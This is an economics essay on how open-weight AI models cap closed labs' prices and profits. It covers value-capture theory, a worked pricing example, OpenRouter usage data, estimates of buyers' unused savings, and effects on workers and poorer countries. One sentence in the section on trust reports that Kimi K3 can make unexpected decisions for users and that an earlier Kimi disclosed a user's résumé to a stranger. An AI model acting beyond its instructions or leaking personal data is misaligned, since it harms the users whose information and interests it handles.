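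Teece's explanation starts with how easily others can imitate an invention. Patents often give little protection, because competitors can design around them. Secrecy works only if a company can sell the product without revealing how to make it, as Coca-Cola does with its syrup. Written knowledge is easier to copy than skills that people learn by practice. If imitation is hard, the inventor has time to acquire whatever else it needs to sell the product, but if imitation is easy, profit depends on complementary assets, such as factories, distribution and repair services. These assets give an advantage only if competitors can't readily obtain them. IBM's personal computer of 1981 was a great success even though it used no advanced components or design.

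Model weights are just files, so they are about as easy to copy as knowledge can be. *Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, says that patents do little to protect models, but labs can keep their weights and training data secret, and much of the craft of training is known only to their employees. A lab that openly releases a model gives up the secrecy of its weights, but it can still keep its training data and know-how to itself. The release also affects labs that keep their own weights secret, because their customers can now use the open model instead.

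Even strong patents may not let an inventor keep most of the value of an invention that has many uses. *Profiting from Innovation in the Digital Economy* (Teece, 2018) gives the example of Pilkington, whose float process had cut the cost of making plate glass by about 75% by 1974. Pilkington couldn't build factories all over the world, so it licensed the process for 6% of revenue, and most of the benefit went to other manufacturers and their customers. Teece counts AI among the technologies with this problem.

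*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimated how much of the value they create innovators keep on average. Suppose competition has pushed the price of a product down to its cost, *C*₀, and an inventor finds a way to make it for *C*₁. If the inventor keeps a fraction *α* of the saving, the new price is *C*₁ + *α*(*C*₀ − *C*₁). If the cost falls from $10 to $6 and *α* is 7%, the new price is $6.28, so the inventor keeps 28 cents of the $4 saving and the buyer gets $3.72.

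To estimate *α*, Nordhaus compared productivity growth with profits in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. If innovators kept much of the value they created, profits should have been much higher when productivity grew quickly. They were only slightly higher, which implied that innovators kept about 7% of the gain in the first year. Nordhaus assumed that this share shrank by about 20% a year as competitors imitated the invention or improved on it. After five years it would be about 2.6%, while buyers would still enjoy the whole saving. Over the life of an innovation, innovators would keep about 2.2% of its social value, and his estimates ranged from 1.3% to 3.3%.

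The 2.2% covers only rents, so a company that only recovers its research costs and earns a normal return has captured nothing by this measure. It is also an average, and drug companies with good patents seem to keep much more. The 20% came from other research, because the data could not determine both numbers at once.

There is still some reason to expect AI companies to capture a small share of the value they create. Nordhaus argued that internet companies would struggle to keep their gains because information is expensive to produce and cheap to reproduce, which is also true of a model's weights. He calculated that capturing 90% of the value they created would have raised the value of their shares by about $5.8 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000, while capturing 7% would have raised it by $410 billion.

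### How an open model limits the price

Suppose several hosts offer the same open model and each can serve a user for a cost *c*. If one charges more than *c*, another can undercut it, so competition pushes the price down to about *c*. Let a user value the open model at *v*ₒ and a closed one at *v*꜀. The open model gives this user a surplus of *v*ₒ − *c*. The closed model, at a price *p*, gives *v*꜀ − *p*. The user will buy the closed model only if it gives at least as much, which means that

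*p* ≤ *c* + (*v*꜀ − *v*ₒ).

The closed lab can charge at most the cost of serving the open model, *c*, plus the extra value its own model gives the buyer, *v*꜀ − *v*ₒ. If the lab's serving cost is also *c*, its profit per user is at most *v*꜀ − *v*ₒ. Garicano and Saa-Requejo write in *Three theses on AI value capture* that "willingness to pay is not the price".

Suppose a lawyer values a month of the closed model at $10 and a month of the open one at $9. A student values them at $3 and $2.70. Either model costs 50 cents a month to serve, and the lab has to charge everyone the same price. When two choices are equally good, the user takes the closed model.

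Without the open model, the lab charges $10 and sells only to the lawyer. Selling to both would require a price of $3, which would cut its profit from $9.50 to $5. Once hosts offer the open model for 50 cents, the lawyer will pay at most $1.50 for the closed one. The lab could also attract the student by charging 80 cents, but it would make only 60 cents in total instead of $1, so it charges $1.50 and still sells only to the lawyer.

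| | Without the open model | With the open model |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's surplus | $0 | $8.50, from the closed model |
| Student's surplus | $0, priced out | $2.20, from the open model |
| Lab's profit | $9.50 | $1.00 |
| Total surplus | $9.50 | $11.70 |

The lawyer gains most from the open model without using it. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the general point that an open release can force down a closed developer's price even if the open model has no market share. An open model's share of use or revenue is therefore a poor measure of its effect on the market.

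Users gain $10.70 in this example, but $8.50 of that is money the lab would otherwise have earned. The remaining $2.20 is new value, and all of it comes from the student, who previously had no model.

The most a closed lab can charge also depends on the kind of work. The open model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat two leading closed models on a software-engineering test but scored far below them on a scientific one. A closed lab may therefore be able to charge scientists much more than the open model costs, but programmers only slightly more.

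### The lag as a period of profit

The lag determines how long the lab can charge the higher price. Suppose a million lawyers and a million students want a model each month, and the closed model is worth selling for 12 months before something better replaces it. The lab earns $9.5 million a month until an open model catches up, and $1 million a month after that. With a lag of *L* months, its profit before training costs, in millions of dollars, is

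9.5*L* + 1 × (12 − *L*) = 12 + 8.5*L*.

If training cost $50 million, the lab recovers it only when *L* is more than about 4.5 months. That is within the range of recent estimates of the lag, but the training cost and the number of users are invented, so the example can't show whether real labs break even. In the example, each extra month of lag earns the lab $8.5 million and costs users $10.7 million. Only months when the model is on sale count, because a finished model that the lab keeps to itself brings in no revenue.

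OpenAI's GPT-5 is a rough real-world example. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI earned about $6 billion in revenue during the four months when GPT-5 was its main model, and spent about $4 billion on running its models. That left $2 billion, before salaries and marketing, to cover the roughly $5 billion spent on research and development in the four months before the launch. At that rate, OpenAI would have needed about ten months to earn back the $5 billion.

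The comparison favors GPT-5 because some of the research began earlier, but disfavors it because some of the research will also help later models. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook GPT-5 within three months. A lab's profitable period ends when any competitor catches up, open or closed, so the time open models take to catch up is only an upper limit on that period.

### Cheap use now and the next model

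With no lag, users in the example would gain $128.4 million over the year, but the lab would lose $38 million. A lab that expected this would not train the model. With a lag of 12 months, the lab would make $64 million and users would gain nothing. At 4.5 months, the lab would break even and users would gain about $80 million. Users do best with the shortest lag at which the lab would still train the model. But nobody sets the lag, and the lab has to pay for training before it knows how long the lag will be.

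An open model reduces a lab's incentive to improve its own model by less than these figures suggest. Suppose the lab can build a successor that the lawyer values at $12 instead of $10. Without an open model, the lab could raise its price from $10 to $12. With the open model still worth $9 to the lawyer, the lab could raise its price from $1.50 to $3.50. It earns an extra $2 per lawyer either way, because the open model eliminates the lab's profit only on abilities that the open model already matches.

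The difference is how long the extra profit lasts. With a million lawyers, the improvement brings in $2 million a month. If no open model matches it during a 12-month product life, the lab earns $24 million. If one matches it after five months, the lab earns only $10 million, and an improvement that cost $15 million would lose money. How quickly open developers catch up therefore matters more to the next investment than how good their current models are.

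Teece expects too little private investment in technologies like AI and wants public policy to make up for it. Garicano and Saa-Requejo are more worried that a few labs will lock in their customers, and propose that a group of countries fund an open model kept one or two steps behind the best models. The two views are compatible if the lag is long enough for labs to recover their costs. A publicly funded model that caught up too quickly could discourage the private investment it depends on, especially if its developers learned from the closed models' outputs.

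Rising training costs make the balance harder to keep. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a leading model has grown about 2.4 times a year. In the example, the next model would cost $120 million, more than the $114 million the lab could earn in a year with no open competitor. The lab could recover that cost only if the number of users, or the amount they would pay, also grew. If the cost and the number of users both grew 2.4 times, the break-even lag would still be about 4.5 months.

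### Where real markets differ from the example

The example starts with a monopoly, but closed labs also compete with each other. When Grok 4.5 went on sale in the summer of 2026, it cost less than half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment*. Suppose the lawyer valued a second closed lab's model at $9.80, and that lab was willing to sell it at cost. The first lab could then charge only 70 cents, and the open model would make no difference to the lawyer. But a few closed labs may be able to avoid a price war that dozens of companies hosting an open model could not, so open models still give buyers some protection against high prices.

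Labs also charge different customers different prices. If the lab could charge the lawyer $10 and the student $3, it would serve both even without an open competitor and keep the entire $12 of surplus. An open model would then only move money from the lab to the users. Real labs approximate this with subscription levels and usage limits. TSE's *How should AI be priced?* (2026) describes an economic model by Alex Smolin and colleagues in which users who value AI least switch to the open model, those who value it most stay with the closed one, and the lab cuts prices for the people in between.

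Hosts don't always sell at cost. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) finds that the cheapest provider able to do a task well earns a much larger margin on some tasks than on others. If hosts added 40 cents to the price of the open model, the closed lab could charge $1.90 instead of $1.50. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosts to sign an agreement with the company, and any fee it charges them would earn Moonshot money and also let closed labs charge more.

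The 50 cents it costs to serve a user is also somebody's income. If 30 cents of it were rent for the chip supplier, the supplier would earn 30 cents in rent if only the lawyer had a model and 60 cents if the student had one too. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think much of the rent in AI goes to chip and memory makers, and to companies that are good at using models. Azoulay and colleagues expect large AI companies to keep more of it, because they control computing capacity, private data and other complementary assets.

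The totals in the table also exclude the cost of training the open model. With a lag of 4.5 months, the model adds $2.2 million of new value a month for 7.5 months, or $16.5 million. If it cost more than that to train, it would reduce total surplus, although users would still be about $80 million better off. Investors may also be paying for some of users' gains. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) warns that AI companies are subsidising their prices and will eventually have to charge enough to make a profit.

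Finally, switching may cost more than the example assumes. A company that builds a product on one model learns how to write instructions for it and where it tends to fail. If moving to the open model would cost the lawyer the equivalent of $2 a month, the closed lab could charge $3.50. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think such costs are small because changing models usually means changing a setting, and because customers keep their own data.

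*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows what could happen if the costs are large. In its mathematical model, a developer may charge little at first so that customers gain experience with its product, then profit later from those who stay. A law that forced the developer to be fully open would make it easier for customers to leave. The developer might then stop trying to keep them and charge a high price immediately, which could leave society worse off than without the law. This problem can disappear if customers can take their experience with them to another AI model.

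## Whether open releases spread the gains from AI

The lawyer and the student in the example both gained from an open model because they chose the better deal. But for most of 2025, real buyers often kept paying for closed models even when a cheaper open one had higher scores. Open releases also affect others, including companies that host models or make chips, workers, and countries without a leading lab. Many of them can download a model without being able to profit from it.

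### How much buyers save

For *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) collected prices and usage from OpenRouter and checked many of their findings against data from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Among models with equal scores on an index of eight benchmarks, open models cost about 90% less per token than closed ones, and 87% less when the researchers also held a model's age and maker constant. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis repeat the 90% figure in a 2026 version for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*.

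The 2025 paper also estimates how strongly buyers respond to price. The researchers measured how usage shifted among companies hosting the same open model when one became cheaper than the others. The price elasticity, which is the percentage change in quantity for each 1% change in price, was −1.11. A host that cut its price by 10% would sell about 12% more tokens and take in about 1% more money. Some of those tokens would come from rival hosts, so total demand must respond less to price than a single host's sales do. The researchers concluded that price cuts are unlikely to raise total spending on AI in the short run, though companies may find many new uses over several years.

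The estimate is preliminary, and it partly reflects OpenRouter's own software, which favours cheaper hosts when customers let it choose. If the estimate is roughly right, cheap open models at first mostly lower the bills of people who already use AI, like the lawyers in the earlier example, and bring in few new users like the students.

A price per token can also mislead, because some models write much more than others to finish the same task. Some open models still save money when this is counted. Google's small open model Gemma 4 did as well as GPT-5 on the 30 tasks in *AgentFloor* (2026), and each task it completed cost about a fifteenth as much on a desktop computer, or a third as much on a rented chip. On a budget of ten cents per task, two open Qwen models succeeded at about 90% of the software-updating tasks in *TimeMachine-bench* (2026), while Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded at less than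 20%. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), GLM-5.3-flash wrote 1.5 times as much as Claude Opus 5, but its run cost $2, compared with $50 for Claude's.

Other savings from open models shrink or disappear when measured by the cost of a whole task. In *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026), an open Qwen model that reasoned at length wrote about ten times as many tokens as OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol and cost 83 cents a run, compared with 61 cents for Sol. On *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 12.4 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 14.7, each at about $1.40 per attempt. Kimi K3 charged half as much per output token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but Taboga (2026) reports in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that running K3 through a full set of benchmarks cost only 29% less. The closed Grok 4.5 cost about a quarter as much as K3.

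The 90% figure is an average for tokens in 2025, so a buyer in late 2026 has to compare specific models on specific tasks. Competition from open models may also explain why some closed models are cheap.

### The $24.8 billion estimate

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) tried to calculate how much buyers lose by not using open models. They studied OpenRouter, which handles just under 1% of the market, from May to September 2025. Closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens processed and 96% of the revenue. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens that summer, compared with $0.23 for open models.

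For each week and each closed model, Nagle and Yue looked for an open model that scored higher on a benchmark and cost less. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 67% on the science test GPQA and cost $2 per million tokens. Alibaba's open Qwen 3 235B scored 75% and cost $0.18, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more. Nagle and Yue then calculated what buyers would have saved by moving all their usage to a qualifying open model. The savings came to 57.4% of OpenRouter's revenue if buyers switched to the best performer, 70.6% if they switched to the best value and 80.0% if they switched to the cheapest.

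Nagle and Yue then applied the middle figure, 70.6%, to the whole market, which they estimated at $35.1 billion for 2025. This gives an unused saving of $24.8 billion. The market estimate came from a survey of technology leaders at 150 companies by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which Nagle and Yue projected to the full year. Two other methods gave a market of $42.7 billion and $60.4 billion. Across all combinations of percentage and market size, the unused saving ranges from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

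Nagle and Yue also estimated that if open models didn't exist, their users would pay only $350 million to $1.23 billion a year for the cheapest closed models that were at least as good. The amount is small partly because few people used open models and partly because some closed models were cheap too. Buyers could therefore have gained part of the $24.8 billion without any open release, by moving from an old closed model to a newer, cheaper one.

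### Whether buyers were making a mistake

Nagle and Yue believe buyers care about more than price and benchmark scores, so they don't treat the whole $24.8 billion as waste. They list possible reasons for staying with a closed model. Some are good, such as better reliability, a supplier to hold liable when something goes wrong, and the cost of rebuilding a product around a different model. Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, notes that the estimate doesn't subtract this switching cost. Other reasons are misunderstandings, such as the belief that using an open model makes a company's data public. The study can't show how much each reason contributes.

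A small difference in reliability could justify the higher price. Suppose a company uses a million tokens to answer 200 customer emails, and each bad answer costs it $5 in staff time. At the 2025 averages, the closed model costs $1.63 more for those emails, so it pays for itself if it prevents one bad answer in about 600. A benchmark of a few hundred questions could easily fail to show a difference that small. Open models also do worse on private tests than on public ones, so some of the closed models that Nagle and Yue counted as inferior were probably better at real work.

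Customers seem to choose cheaper models when quality matters less to them. Demirer and colleagues found that customers paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens for translation in late 2025, but $1.40 for improving a website's search ranking. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, also concludes that customers use closed models for high-value tasks and open ones for large volumes of lower-value work.

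There is also evidence that customers stay with a model out of habit. Demirer and colleagues found that even among Azure customers that used several models, most put more than 90% of their usage into one. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* reports that a new model rarely draws users away from a rival lab. Loyal customers may be satisfied, or they may have stopped looking for alternatives. The strongest sign that many had stopped looking is that OpenRouter's customers switched quickly in 2026, when the leading American labs' closed models lost most of their share of the tokens. Open models had improved by then, so the shift doesn't prove that the earlier choices were wrong, but it makes it hard to believe that most of the work needed a closed model.

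The Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* calls the low use of open models "a structural phenomenon with billions of dollars at stake". The foundation promotes open-source software, and Nagle is its chief economist. Billions of dollars in avoidable spending is plausible, but $24.8 billion looks more like an upper limit than a best guess. Nearly all of the savings would be a transfer from labs to their customers rather than new value.

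### Hosts and chip suppliers

Open release created much of the hosting business. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies running models for customers on OpenRouter in November 2024 and 90 in December 2025. Most of the new companies served open models. Fourteen open models had at least ten hosts each. Prices for the same model still vary widely, so some hosts probably earn good margins by being faster or better known.

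Hosts need chips, and free weights don't make chips cheaper. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it couldn't serve them all. Quarterly revenue at Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Taboga sees this as an example of the Jevons paradox, in which total consumption of a resource rises as it becomes cheaper to use. That could fit with the low elasticity Demirer and colleagues measured, since they measured it over the short run. But closed labs were also buying huge numbers of chips, so nobody can say how much of Nvidia's growth came from open models.

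The US telecommunications agency NTIA warned in *Competition, Innovation, and Research* that open weights can make the industry look more competitive than it is, because a few companies may still control most of the computing power and skilled staff. Customers can choose among dozens of hosts while much of their money ends up with the same few suppliers.

### The argument that open weights democratise AI

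Supporters of open release often say that it democratises AI, by which they mean that ordinary people and small companies get a share in a technology that a few labs would otherwise control. The argument needs four premises:

1. Anyone can obtain the model without asking its developer.
2. People who obtain it can afford to put it to use.
3. They can adapt and improve it without depending on the developer.
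4. They keep the gains from using it.

The first premise is true for nearly everyone. The exceptions are mostly large companies, such as the big hosts that need Moonshot's agreement to sell Kimi K3.

People who only want to use an open model can pay a host a few cents or run a small model on a good desktop computer. Building a product or service is harder. Taboga points out that it takes chips, machine-learning staff, and systems for testing and monitoring, so only a small minority of AI customers can turn weights into a working service, and for the rest "weights are an input they cannot use".

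Small firms have the most trouble with these fixed costs. At average 2025 prices, a firm that used a billion tokens a year would save $1,630 by switching to open models, which buys very little engineering. If the switch cost $40,000, the firm would need to use about 25 billion tokens to recover the money. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* argues more generally that AI systems cost so much to develop upfront that a firm needs to use them very widely to break even.

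Some small technology companies benefit. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. A shop or a dental practice is more likely to benefit from a finished product that someone else builds on an open model. NTIA expects open weights to make such products easier to build, because a startup can build a legal or customer-service tool without paying to develop a model. According to the 2026 journal article that asator quotes in *KI ist anders*, these products "remain in their infancy" in all but a few industries.

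The third premise is the weakest, according to *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024), an essay for the legal website Lawfare. Supporters often compare open models to Linux, the free operating system that thousands of programmers improve together. Anyone can send a correction to Linux, or copy the code and develop it in a new direction, as Apple did with other open-source code to build its own operating system. But outsiders who have a model's weights without its training data can fine-tune the model but not change its basic design. They could not have built Llama 3 from Llama 2, so Meta alone decided what the next model would be.

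Armilla, a company in the AI business, replies in *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models* that missing training data matters a great deal for science and accountability, but less for competition. A company doesn't have to rebuild a model to depend less on its supplier. Nobel and colleagues concede that open models reduce engineering costs and free customers from uncertainty about OpenAI's prices and availability.

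The two sides are mostly talking about different kinds of power. Customers with open weights can leave a supplier, and the savings above show that this is worth a lot. But they still have little say over what the next model will be like or whether anyone will publish it. Open weights therefore do much to "democratise" AI in the sense of cheaper and more secure access, but very little in the sense of shared control over the technology.

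### Workers

The fourth premise fails when the person using the model works for someone else. Suppose a company can automate $50,000 of work a year with a closed model for $10,000 or an open one for $2,000. It gains $40,000 with the closed model and $48,000 with the open one. The extra $8,000 comes from the lab, and the worker who did the job gets none of it. At the same prices, a task worth $5,000 a year is worth automating only with the open model. A lower price for AI can therefore put more jobs at risk.

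Workers can still gain as customers if competition forces companies to lower prices. They can also gain as employees if cheaper production increases demand enough to create more work than it eliminates. A self-employed translator benefits directly from a cheap model, at least until clients expect lower fees.

Software development offers early evidence of how AI affects jobs. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that employment of American software developers rose 8.5% in 2025, to a record of about 2.2 million, while AI coding tools spread quickly. In March 2026 it was about 4% higher than a year earlier. Microsoft suggests that cheaper software has increased demand for software, but it sells a coding tool and says it is too early to know the full effect. The tools it credits come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, so these figures are weak evidence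 about open release. No study reviewed here separates the effect of open models on workers from that of AI in general.

### Countries without a leading lab

Microsoft also estimates how many working-age people use generative AI in the richer "Global North" and the poorer "Global South".

| Share of people who | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI in the first half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% |
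| Used AI in the second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% |
| Used AI in the first quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% |
| Have internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Have basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |

The gap in AI use between the North and the South widened from 9.8 to 12.1 percentage points, even though strong open models were available throughout. Proportionally, though, use grew at almost the same rate in both, by about 20% in the North and 18% in the South. The gap might have grown faster without open models.

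Much of the gap in AI use between the North and the South comes from differences in internet access rather than licences, and open weights can't help people who have no connection or electricity. If everyone who uses AI has internet access, about 31% of internet users in the North use AI, compared with about 23% in the South. That gap is about 7 points, compared with 12 points when people without internet access are included. The calculation is rough because the age groups in the data don't quite match.

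DeepSeek is the best evidence that open release benefits poorer countries. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that people in Africa use it two to four times as much as people in other regions. Its market share is 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, where American services face restrictions. Microsoft attributes this to the model's open licence, its free chatbot, and promotion through partners such as Huawei.

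But a company can offer a free chatbot without releasing the model's weights. Someone in Lagos or Havana who uses DeepSeek's app depends on DeepSeek's computers, just as a ChatGPT user depends on OpenAI's. If DeepSeek had kept its weights private and offered the same free app, the app would probably have attracted most of the same users.

Open weights matter more to companies and researchers who want to build something themselves. Coinlive's *China Surges Ahead In AI Race With DeepSeek* quotes Bright Simons, an analyst at the Ghanaian think tank IMANI, as saying that Africans can't afford very expensive alternatives and so have to use Llama or Chinese models. Microsoft's figures probably miss some of this activity, because they come from usage data from Microsoft's own products. AM 590 The Answer's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* notes that the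 company also has an interest in wider AI use.

Closed models can spread quickly in a new country too. The share of South Koreans using AI rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 37.1% in early 2026. Microsoft credits government policy, a craze for AI-generated pictures, and improvements in how well OpenAI's models handle Korean. On questions from the national university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75, and GPT-5 scored 100. But South Korea is rich and one of OpenAI's largest markets, so OpenAI had good reason to improve its models' Korean. Labs have much less reason to improve their models in languages whose speakers have little money.

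### Gains that prices miss

Open weights let speakers of a language that AI labs have neglected adapt a model themselves. NTIA expects this to help communities that large companies consider too small or unprofitable to serve. African projects such as Masakhane and InkubaLM are trying to meet local needs, but there is little evidence yet of how many people they reach. Adapting a model requires text in the language and people with the right skills, and both may be scarce in the places that would benefit most.

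Open release can also improve privacy, depending on who runs the model. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own servers can keep its patients' records in the building. A doctor who types the same records into DeepSeek's free chatbot sends them to a company in China, where, as Taboga notes, the law requires companies to cooperate with state intelligence. Using an outside host that the hospital trusts offers a level of privacy between these two.

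Open weights also protect customers from their suppliers. NTIA mentions the risk that a closed lab will cut off a startup that competes with it. Suppose a company would lose $200,000 if its supplier withdrew a model with no replacement available, but only $50,000 if it could switch to an open model. If the chance of withdrawal is 5% a year, having the open model available is worth $7,500 a year to the company, even if the company never uses it.

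Nagle and Yue's figure of up to $1.23 billion for the value that open models already provide doesn't include this protection. It also leaves out fine-tuned models and any knowledge that other developers gain from an open release, which the researchers think could be worth more than the savings they measured. How much a customer gains from the protection depends on how easily it can switch to an open model. A bank with its own engineers could switch in an emergency, but a small clinic would probably need to find someone to do it.

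## Whether AI labs can profit when comparable models are free

The easier it is for a bank or a clinic to switch to an open model, the less a closed lab can charge it. Some people conclude that AI models will become a commodity, a product so similar from every seller that buyers choose by price alone, and that a closed lab's margins will vanish once open models are about as good as its own. Others think labs sell a service, and published weights replace only part of it.

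Both sides can accept that an open model limits a closed lab's profit to the extra value of its own model, which was $1 a month for the lawyer in the earlier example. If that extra value comes only from model quality, it shrinks as open models improve. But if much of it comes from reliability, support and the trouble of switching models, it can last even when the two models are equally good.

### What customers buy besides the weights

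Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, argues that labs sell a service. A company that subscribes to a coding agent gets a model and several things that don't come with downloaded weights: a harness (the software that writes the model's instructions, calls it repeatedly and handles its failures), tools such as a web browser and a search system that finds current information, enough computers to answer quickly, and promises about uptime, security and support.

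Some of these assets protect a lab much better than others. Teece's test is whether competitors can readily obtain the asset. Few companies have an index of the whole web or a large stock of spare chips. But a harness is ordinary software, and a single developer published one, ARTEX, that works with both open and closed models. Speed depends on who is running the model. At its release, Kimi K3 produced about 33 tokens a second, less than half as many as Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but the open GLM-5.2 produced 177.

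Customers also have reasons to stay with their current provider. Taboga lists saved conversations, permissions set up for agents, connections to other software, and tests tuned to one model's behaviour. Agents probably make switching harder, because a company that lets a model change its code has more to set up again than one that only asks it questions.

A lab can also make direct comparison harder by selling a range of products. Anthropic's models run from Fable down to the smaller Haiku, so a rival that matches Fable doesn't replace the others. Models also differ in whether they handle images, sound or video, and in style. A programmer may want short technical answers, while a teacher may want patient ones. But the many open developers can offer variety too.

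Trust matters most to banks, hospitals, law firms and governments. They need to know where their data goes and whom they can sue, and a model's weights alone don't give them a company to sign a contract with. Taboga notes that Moonshot acknowledged that K3 can make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous, and that an earlier version of Kimi disclosed one user's résumé to a stranger. However, an established cloud company could host the same open model and sign the contract. The cloud company would then earn money from the customer's need for trust, and the lab would not.

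The last of these protections is private data. Google has its search index and YouTube, xAI has the posts on X, and Anthropic and OpenAI have records of how businesses and consumers use their models. Each time a user corrects a model, the lab learns something about what a good answer looks like, and competitors can't buy that information.

Taboga concludes that open weights shift rents within the AI industry without eliminating them. The precedent is open-source software. Open and closed software both make money today, though many software companies in the 1990s saw open source as a threat to their existence. Many buyers wanted a supplier that would provide support, demand grew enormously, and companies selling closed software learned to profit from the free product. Microsoft now sells Linux on its cloud, and Oracle came to own MySQL, a free rival to its own database.

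But Taboga also points out that companies lost money when their main product had a free substitute. The precedent is therefore more encouraging for Google or Microsoft, which have other large businesses, than for Anthropic or OpenAI, which rely more on selling their models.

### Market shares on OpenRouter

OpenRouter's customers can easily switch models, so their behaviour shows what happens when few of these protections apply. Taboga estimated the share of tokens that went to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

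| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models from the four labs (trillion tokens) | The four labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four labs' share fell by almost two thirds, even though their volume grew nearly fortyfold. They lost only two percentage points in the year after DeepSeek released R1. Almost all of the fall came in the next six months, the first half of 2026, when their volume almost tripled but everyone else's grew about sixteenfold. Cheap open models had been available throughout, so price alone doesn't explain the timing. Open models probably also had to become good enough for the long agent tasks that use the most tokens.

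These figures exaggerate how much business the four labs have lost. OpenRouter has only a tiny share of the market, and it attracts customers who want to compare models. Its data leave out ChatGPT subscribers and companies that buy directly from a lab or through their usual cloud supplier. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The data also leave out companies that run open models on their own machines, which would make the labs' losses look smaller than they are.

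Closed models' share of tokens also differs from their share of revenue. At the average prices Nagle and Yue found in 2025, closed models cost about eight times as much as open ones, so a 23% share of tokens would bring in about 71% of the revenue. The figure for July 2026 may be quite different, since K3 costs much more than the open models of 2025 did.

### Revenue, profit and valuation

The labs' accounts are a better guide to whether they can make money. The adjusted margins in this table leave out pay in shares.

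| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, second quarter | −150% | 19% |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | −109% | 11% |
| Annualised revenue, October 2026 | About $50 billion | About $81 billion |
| Valuation | $852 billion, the latest as of June | $1.5 to $2 trillion, the reported target in October |

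OpenAI's figures come from documents for investors. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal, puts its adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion for the third quarter, up from $10.1 billion in the second. Share-based pay cost another $2.6 billion. The margins imply that revenue rose by about $3.3 billion and costs by about $4.1 billion, so OpenAI grew fast but got no closer to breaking even in dollars.

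Annualised revenue is a company's revenue from a recent month or so, scaled up to a full year. The company hasn't actually earned that amount, and the figure can change abruptly. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that OpenAI's October figure of $50 billion was $20 billion lower than the one it had given investors a month earlier.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion, but an operating loss of $693 million under standard accounting and a net loss of $80.7 billion. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, explains that about $72.4 billion of the net loss came from revaluing convertible notes and other financing, mainly because Anthropic's valuation had risen. The operating figures are therefore a better guide to the business. Computing and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion, or 55% of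 revenue.

A valuation reflects what investors expect a company to earn later. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was valued at $852 billion while losing more than a dollar for each dollar of sales. In July, Moonshot was reportedly seeking a stock-market listing at about $30 billion, with recurring revenue of $300 million a year, as Taboga notes. That is 100 times revenue, compared with about 19 to 25 times for Anthropic, based on its reported target valuation and October's annualised revenue. Moonshot's valuation and revenue don't show whether it makes a profit.

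Anthropic's results count against the strongest form of the commodity argument. The company had a positive adjusted margin in the third quarter, even though GLM-5.2 was available throughout and K3 and GLM-5.3 came out during it. The margin fell from 19% to 11%, as would be expected if models were priced like commodities. But Mowshowitz (2026), who also reports the 11% figure in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower growth to several unpopular Claude models, an impressive OpenAI model and perhaps the season. One quarter of results isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

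OpenAI's losses are limited evidence of how open models affect labs' profits. A lab can lose money because customers won't pay enough or because it is spending heavily on its next models. The earlier estimate that GPT-5 brought in more than it cost to run suggests that research spending was the larger cause of OpenAI's losses, at least in 2025.

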